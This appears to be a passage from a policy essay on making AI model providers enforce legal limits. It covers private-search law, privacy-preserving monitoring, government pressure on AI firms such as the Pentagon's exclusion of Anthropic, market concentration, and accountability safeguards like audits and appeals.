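Liability also affects how readily a company refers users to the authorities. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are suing over a referral that OpenAI didn't make, while people referred by mistake usually can't prove much financial loss. A company therefore has good reason to set a low threshold for referral, like the banks that report customers they barely suspect.

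### When a company's search counts as the state's

The Fourth Amendment in the United States and its equivalent in Canada restrict searches by the government. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effects on constitutional rights, describes the purpose of the Canadian protection as preventing unreasonable intrusion on privacy "by the state". A company that reads its customers' conversations on its own initiative doesn't violate either protection.

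The Fourth Amendment may apply to a company that searches because the government told it to. American courts treat a private party as an arm of the government if officials compel the search or are closely enough involved in it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment even to drug tests that federal rules allowed railroads to carry out but didn't require. The government had made plain that it wanted the tests and had removed legal obstacles to them.

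Under American law, a provider that learns of child abuse material on its service must report it to NCMEC, and a large provider that knowingly fails to do so faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offense. But the same law explicitly doesn't require providers to monitor their users or search for the material. Congress may have chosen this unusual design partly because, if it required the search, defendants could argue that every provider was conducting government searches without a warrant, and courts might exclude the evidence. Because scanning is voluntary, courts have generally treated it as a private search.

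*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) concerned what happens after a provider reports a user. AOL's software scanned an email from Walter Ackerman and found that one of its four attached images matched a known abuse image. AOL sent the email to NCMEC without anyone at the company opening it, and an NCMEC analyst opened the email and all four images. A federal appeals court, in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, ruled that NCMEC was a government entity or at least acted as the government's agent. The court also found that the analyst had gone beyond AOL's search and carried out a new one by opening the email and the other attachments. In 2020, the same court ruled that prosecutors could still use the evidence because NCMEC had acted in good faith.

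The ruling protects users less than it might seem to. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that officials can generally repeat a private search without a warrant as long as they don't go beyond it. If an AOL employee had opened all four images first, NCMEC's analyst could probably have looked at them too. If a provider's staff read flagged conversations carefully before referring them, they make fewer mistakes, but the police also have less need for a warrant.

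Federal privacy law doesn't necessarily fill the gap. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what companies that carry or store communications may disclose, but it lets them give messages to the government voluntarily if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The ruling in the Tumbler Ridge case raises the possibility that the law doesn't protect some chatbot conversations at all, though the ruling concerned one dead user's accounts and may not apply to other users.

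The fourth premise is therefore right about voluntary monitoring and mostly wrong about monitoring that a statute requires. Monitoring to avoid liability falls between the two. A company that scans conversations to avoid lawsuits can say that nobody ordered it to, but a user could cite *Skinner* and argue that the government had made clear it wanted the scanning. Courts have not settled the question. A legislature that wanted the monitoring without the constitutional limits would have reason to prefer liability to an explicit duty to monitor.

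### Whether companies can resist the state

Defenders of provider enforcement reply that a company can protect its users from the government. In *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein describes how large technology companies do this. They insist on proper legal process, challenge demands in court, design products so that they can't read users' data, and lobby for tighter legal limits on surveillance. In 2016, for example, Apple fought an order to help the FBI unlock the iPhone of a dead mass shooter. An individual user would rarely have the money for such a fight, or even know about the demand.

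Rozenshtein's argument concerns demands that a company can refuse or delay. A reporting duty removes that choice, because the company must hand over information before anyone asks. Companies also resist when it suits them. After Edward Snowden's revelations in 2013, American technology companies had a commercial reason to show foreign customers that they weren't helping US intelligence. A provider that wants government contracts or fears new regulation may be less willing to resist. OpenAI's refusal to give British Columbia the chat history protected a user's privacy, but it also kept potentially damaging evidence from a government that was preparing to sue.

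### Monitoring without reading individuals' conversations

Providers can learn about misuse without staff reading particular people's conversations. Anthropic described one system for this, Clio, in December 2024. Clio uses Claude to summarize each conversation without identifying details. It then groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small, because a topic that only a few people discuss could identify them. Claude writes a description of each remaining group and checks it for private information. In a test on artificial conversations whose topics were known in advance, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

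A regulator could use such a tool to find out whether recruitment software increasingly rejects people without any visible approval. It could then decide how many inspectors to hire without learning any employer's name. Clio can't help catch a particular violator while it hides individuals. But when Anthropic runs Clio to enforce its own rules, authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts. A court can also demand the original conversations for as long as the provider keeps them.

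Apple's Private Cloud Compute and the chatbot Confer, from Moxie Marlinspike, creator of the messaging app Signal, go further by running models on servers meant to prevent even their operators from reading the prompts. The user's device checks a certificate that shows which program the server is running, then encrypts the prompt so that only that program can read it. The server keeps no readable copy after it answers. If the hardware is secure, the operator has nothing to hand over, which removes the second and third premises. In October 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from several kinds of protected processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000, though they needed physical access to the machine.

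An encrypted service can still run some safeguards. The program could include a classifier that blocks requests for help with a nerve agent, or one that interrupts a suicidal user and displays a helpline number, as Bill C-34 would require. But no human can review the conversation or refer it to the police. If Van Rootselaar had used an encrypted service, OpenAI's reviewers would never have seen the account. The operator could also learn of classifier failures only through tests and users' complaints. Bill C-34 seems to permit such a service, since an operator with no way to notify the police can report that it has no criteria for doing so.

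A design duty can often avoid the problem. A company that builds the sign-off lock into its recruitment software has nothing to report, because the records stay with the retailer. This works because the example rule requires a step that software can enforce. No such step would stop a person from planning a shooting, and a person whose conversation the chatbot ends can open another account.

### Compared with inspectors

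The alternative to provider enforcement also involves surveillance. The 120 inspectors described at the start would be government employees, and they would read about 520,000 files a year.

A monitoring duty on model providers would expose more people, because software would have to sort through all business requests to find the 52 million covered decisions. If staff then checked one percent of those, they would read the same 520,000 files that the inspectors would have read. They would also learn less than an inspector, who can ask the manager what happened.

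| Approach | What software outside the employer reads | What outsiders read | What the state receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors with a one percent sample | Nothing | 520,000 files | The same files |
| Monitoring and reporting by model providers | All business requests | Flagged and sampled cases | Reports, and records on demand |
| Sign-off lock and headcount check | Nothing | No real files | Whether each customer has 50 or more staff |

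Employers also have rights against inspectors that they don't have against providers. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* that a business could refuse entry to a federal safety inspector who had no warrant. An employer knows when an inspector arrives and can call a lawyer, but it has no similar chance to object when a provider's classifier scans its requests. Its job applicants don't know which provider has their CVs.

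For violent crime, the police could instead read everyone's conversations with AI directly, which would be worse than what OpenAI does. They could also wait for a report from a teacher or a relative, as they did before chatbots existed. That exposes far fewer people, but the police get no warning about someone who has told only a chatbot about their plans.

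## Concentrated power over AI access, and ways to hold it to account

A provider that can read a customer's prompts can usually cut the customer off as well. Farrell and Newman (2019) separate these two powers in *Weaponized Interdependence*, a study of how states exploit global networks. Such networks tend to develop hubs that carry most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to learn what others are doing (the "panopticon effect") or to shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

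One of Farrell and Newman's two main cases is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose messaging system banks use to arrange international transfers. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. In the other case, the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that they cut another country off. Farrell and Newman conclude that a state needs suitable domestic institutions as well as authority over the hub.

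US courts and agencies can demand records from American AI companies, and US export laws let the government exclude people from access to AI. The June 2026 directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The Commerce Department revoked the directive 18 days later, according to the regulatory database Digital Policy Alert.

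The two powers also affect each other. To exclude a group of people, a company must first find out who belongs to it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. But a provider that excludes someone also stops learning about them. A banned user who switches to a downloaded open-weight model stops appearing in any provider's records, so a government that mainly wants information has a reason to let some violators keep their access.

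Farrell and Newman write about states, but Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, applies the term to any "actor" that exploits its position in a network to gain bargaining power, and that actor can be a company.

### Pressure without a law

A government that passes a law has to publish it and defend it in court. When only a few firms control access to AI, officials can sometimes get the same result with a private request, and the people affected may never find out why they lost a service.

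Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department effort that began in 2013, investigated banks and payment processors that handled money for fraudulent merchants, and sent them more than 50 subpoenas. A bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), had meanwhile published a list of merchant types it associated with high risk. It included lawful businesses such as gun dealers and payday lenders alongside Ponzi schemes. Payday lenders sued, saying that regulators had privately pushed banks to drop them.

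The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department had ended the operation by 2017. The FDIC's inspector general found no evidence that the agency had used the list to target banks, but some bankers had taken the list as a sign of disapproval. That impression can be enough to make a bank close a small account, since annoying its regulator could hurt the bank far more than losing the account.

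The US Supreme Court set a limit on such pressure in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA) accused Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, of offering to go easy on the insurer Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment, because officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. Officials may still try to persuade companies. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

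The *Vullo* ruling is hard to use. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court held that social media users could not sue federal officials over the removal of their posts. The users had not adequately linked the removals to official pressure, since the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. A retailer that lost its recruitment software after a regulator's phone call would have the same difficulty proving that the call caused the loss. It probably couldn't invoke the First Amendment at all, because nobody would be punishing it for an opinion.

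### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government punished a provider for limiting the government's own use of AI. Anthropic's terms for national security customers prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On March 3 he formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. On March 6 the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

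The courts have split on whether the administration unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found that it had, and struck down a parallel designation under another law. The judge also blocked a government-wide ban and an order forbidding military contractors to do any business with the company. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude by two votes to one, and rejected the retaliation claim.

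Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

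The Pentagon has a serious argument. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation, and any customer that depends on a provider could have a similar worry. One can also fairly ask why a private company should decide what an elected government's army may do. But a customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy from someone else. The administration went much further and tried to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all.

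Some of that effect may spread without an order. After the September ruling, lawyers writing in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

A provider's contract is therefore weak protection against state misuse of AI. A smaller company with one big government customer would probably have accepted the new terms. A law prohibiting mass surveillance would bind the Pentagon whichever provider it used.

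### The NSA and cryptography research

In the second half of 2026, AI companies told the US government that their unreleased models were making rapid progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a December Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). Its anonymous sources say Anthropic paused in October and Google in November.

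The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI answered in a joint statement on December 5. They confirmed that they had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography and reported them to the government, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. The statement doesn't mention a pause, and it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes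 that it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

According to VandeHei, the NSA's involvement goes beyond cryptography, and the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, "like a secret regulatory regime". He says the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei considers the cooperation on encryption good governance, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, because attackers could learn where to look from a detailed public order.

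The choice of the NSA is harder to defend, because it breaks codes as part of its own work and so benefits from weaknesses that everyone else would want fixed. In 2013, leaked documents suggested that it had planted a weakness in a published American standard for generating random numbers, and the agency that published the standard withdrew it the next year. If the NSA sees new findings first, it could keep one for itself. In this case, though, it publicly urged organizations to move to safer encryption.

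### Companies that use the position themselves

In November 2026, The Information reported that Nvidia had begun demanding customer lists from neoclouds, the smaller cloud hosts that mostly rent out its chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the report. Before Nvidia allocates any chips, a neocloud has to name its customers and state how much capacity each one needs. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data center falls behind schedule. The company declined to comment and has not published the requirements.

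The November rule on remote access gives Nvidia a good reason to ask whether a neocloud serves Chinese companies. A complete customer list reveals much more, including which AI companies are growing, and Nvidia has commercial reasons to want that information. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* describes growing questions about a possible glut of chips in 2027, and a customer list helps show whether demand for chips is real. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* describes the company as something like a central bank for these firms. A neocloud that objects to handing over its customer list risks losing both its chip supply and its financing.

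Limits set by companies have also gone further than the November rule, which requires no license for data centers that stay below its threshold. Nvidia had said before the rule that it wouldn't sell to hosts that rented more than half their capacity to Chinese firms. According to Faisal, some distributors then told neoclouds they wouldn't supply anyone who rented any capacity to such firms.

A ban by a model provider or an online service can seriously harm a user. In 2022 the New York Times reported on a father who had photographed his young son's infected groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed his account. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account, and he lost his email, his phone number and years of photographs.

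A provider can use the same power against a competitor. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with only a few days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, which makes programming software, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf's customers had done nothing to cause the cutoff. If a model provider banned a recruitment software maker with 500 employers as customers, all 500 would lose their tool, and they couldn't use the provider's appeal process because they have no accounts there.

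### Rules that favor large firms

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that a few firms' control of chips, cloud computing and advanced models is itself a reason to regulate. They expect harms including high prices, discrimination against rivals, fragile supply and too much influence over politics and public information. They also suggest that familiar problems with AI, such as bias and loss of privacy, may result partly from a lack of competition.

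They recommend adopting rules in advance, like those for railways and electricity grids, rather than waiting for antitrust lawsuits, which usually come after the damage. A company might have to keep its cloud business separate from its model business, or serve all customers on equal terms. They also propose public options, meaning computing services run by the government. These would give people another supplier but could be worse for privacy than private services, since the government would hold the prompts from the start.

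Duties on providers could increase concentration, because fixed compliance costs weigh most on the smallest firms. The best evidence comes from the EU's data protection regulation, which took effect in 2018. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology suppliers that websites used, for advertising and similar purposes, before and after that date. The number of suppliers per website fell by 15% soon afterwards, and the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining share. The total number of suppliers recovered within months, so at least part of the effect was temporary.

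Defenders of provider enforcement answer that a few regulated firms are easier to audit than millions of users. A regulator could place 24 of the 120 inspectors from the earlier example at each of five model providers, where they could study how the company works instead of sampling strangers' files. Central banks supervise large banks in a similar way. But a regulator can't easily close a company that many people depend on. In 2012, American prosecutors fined HSBC $1.9 billion for failures that let Mexican drug cartels launder money, but did not take it to criminal trial, partly because they feared harming the financial system. Withdrawing OpenAI's permission to operate would take its services away from around a billion users.

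Competition among providers also makes limits harder to enforce. Kraakman's framework requires that a violator refused by one gatekeeper can't easily find another, but an honest customer refused by mistake needs to be able to find one. Suppose each provider independently refuses 90% of violators and, by mistake, 5% of honest customers. If everyone who is refused tries the other provider, going from one provider to two would cut the share of honest customers shut out from 5% to 0.25%, but raise the share of violators who get access from 10% to 19%.

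| Number of providers | Violators who find one willing to serve them | Honest customers whom all of them refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 19% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.00003% |

With five providers, hardly any honest customers lose all service, but four in ten violators still get access. If the providers shared a blacklist, they would act like a single provider, and honest customers banned by mistake could not switch to another. Real providers probably fall between these two cases, because they use similar software and make some of the same mistakes. A legislator who wants both competition and strict enforcement has to reduce the providers' errors, for instance with a good appeal process.

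### Who can check the power

Accountability can mean that people are able to read a rule, contest a decision made under it, inspect whoever applies it, or take away the power to apply it. The cases above differ considerably on these points, and a government inspector visiting an employer is a useful comparison.

| Use of power | Who can read the rule | Who can contest a decision | Who can inspect | Who can end it |
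|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspector | Everyone | The employer, in court | Courts and legislators | Legislators |
| November 2026 chip rule | Everyone | License applicants, with very limited access to courts | Congress | Commerce Department or Congress |
| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic | Everyone can read the statute | Anthropic, in court | Courts and Congress | Pentagon, courts or Congress |
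| NSA's request | The companies | No known procedure | Congress's intelligence committees | The NSA or the president |
| Nvidia's reported demand | Neoclouds | No known procedure | Antitrust authorities | Nvidia |
| Provider's account ban | Everyone can read the usage policy | The user, inside the company | Regulators in some countries | The provider |

Formal exclusion by the government is fairly easy to hold to account because it leaves a document and someone with standing to sue, but this isn't guaranteed. The government had not published the June directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* analyzed it, so outsiders knew its contents only from Anthropic's description. In most of these cases, the company has standing, not its users. A user in Toronto who lost access to Claude in June had nothing to appeal.

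### Safeguards and how they have failed

Publishing the rules is the simplest safeguard. The US Treasury publishes the names of people under sanctions, so a bank knows whom to refuse, and the person refused knows the reason and can ask for removal. But officials can publish a law and keep its interpretation secret. The Patriot Act of 2001 let investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006, a court that met in secret interpreted this to cover the call records of a huge number of Americans, and a few phone companies delivered them to the NSA daily. The public learned of this only through Edward Snowden's leak in 2013, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorized it.

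A person who has lost a service also needs a reason and someone independent to hear an appeal. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service hears complaints from bank customers, including some whose accounts the bank has closed. It is free for customers, its decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it, and it finds for the customer in roughly a third of cases. When no reason is given, a mistake can take years to correct. In 2004 an FBI agent put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the American no-fly list by ticking the wrong boxes on a form. She needed nearly a decade and a federal trial to establish the mistake, because the government wouldn't confirm that she was on the list. AI providers' appeals are faster, but each provider decides the appeals against its own bans.

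A warrant requirement protects records that a company holds about its users. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. But the judge who decides whether to issue a warrant hears only the government's side. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. No one was in court to point them out to the judges who approved the surveillance.

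#### Outside audits and the White House accord

Auditors can catch problems that no individual user could see. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, examined the phone records program with access to classified files. In 2014 it reported that it had found no terrorist threat to the United States where the program made a concrete difference to the investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. Such checks can be fragile, however. President Trump dismissed the board's Democratic members in January 2025, which left it with too few members to do its main work.

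An auditor has less reason to find fault with a company that selects and pays it. Facebook agreed in 2011 to regular outside reviews of its privacy practices. In 2017 its auditor, PwC, reported that the company's privacy controls were working effectively, even though the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had held data on tens of millions of users without their consent during part of the period PwC reviewed.

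The largest American test of outside audits for AI is about to begin. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

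The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud hosts, are not on the list. Because the accord is voluntary, it is unclear what would happen to a company that missed a deadline or received a bad report. An audit of safety controls would not necessarily examine how many customers a company wrongly banned or what it gave to the police unless the auditors' instructions included those questions.

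#### Equal service, separate enforcement and expiry dates

A duty to serve everyone on equal terms would limit the damage from arbitrary bans. Since 2016, anyone legally resident in the EU has had a right to a basic bank account, and a bank can refuse only on specified grounds, such as rules against money laundering. A similar law for AI could require a provider to state which of the specified grounds applies to each refusal. But equal treatment is hard to verify when the company controls a complicated service. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion and ordered it to treat rival shopping sites like its own in search results. Years later, rivals still complained that the changes had not brought their visitors back. A model provider could likewise give a competitor slower answers without refusing it access.

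Another safeguard is to separate those who write the rules from those who apply them and those who investigate failures. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but writes no safety rules, so it can criticize the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) freely. But the FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Provider enforcement also relies on the regulated company's staff, so someone outside the company needs to repeat some of their checks. The NSA's proposed role has the opposite problem, because the agency would help write the rules and then be the first to see their results.

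Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a power. The Patriot Act's provision on business records expired in March 2020, and Congress didn't renew it. But a government that wants to keep a power can often find another legal basis. When the main US law on export controls lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it annually, until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018.

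### Whether the limit strengthens AI suppliers

A limit on delegation is meant to keep people in charge of important decisions. Critics can argue that enforcing it through model providers would do the reverse, because it would give the companies that sell AI legal authority over the people who use it. The companies would also learn which employers rely on AI for which decisions, and they would earn more if they enforced the limit loosely.

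The providers would also use AI to enforce the limits. Software probably already makes most decisions to ban accounts. The example rule would require a retailer to have a named person reject a job applicant, but it would let a provider's software ban the retailer without a person deciding. Legislators could fix this by applying the rule to providers as well, at least for business customers. Having people decide those bans would be affordable, since most of the millions of accounts providers ban probably don't belong to established businesses.

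Defenders of limits on AI use can reply that providers also gain power when there are no limits. A retailer that leaves hiring entirely to a model will eventually have no managers who can choose between applicants, and will have to accept whatever price and terms the provider sets. If its managers still review every application, it can do without the model for a week. Providers can already ban people under terms they wrote themselves, and a law could reduce that power by listing the permitted grounds for a ban and requiring a right of appeal to an outside body.

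Which effect is larger depends mostly on how much the law leaves to the provider's judgment. A sign-off lock in recruitment software leaves very little, because the legislature decides what the lock must do, every customer gets the same lock, and the retailer's own manager makes the decision. Under a monitoring duty, a model provider would have to judge from incomplete evidence which customers were breaking the rule, and those judgments could put a company out of business.

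If a regulator relies on five providers to enforce the law, it may also gain a reason to oppose breaking up the largest ones, even when a competition authority wants to. Each new competitor is another company to supervise and another place for violators to go.
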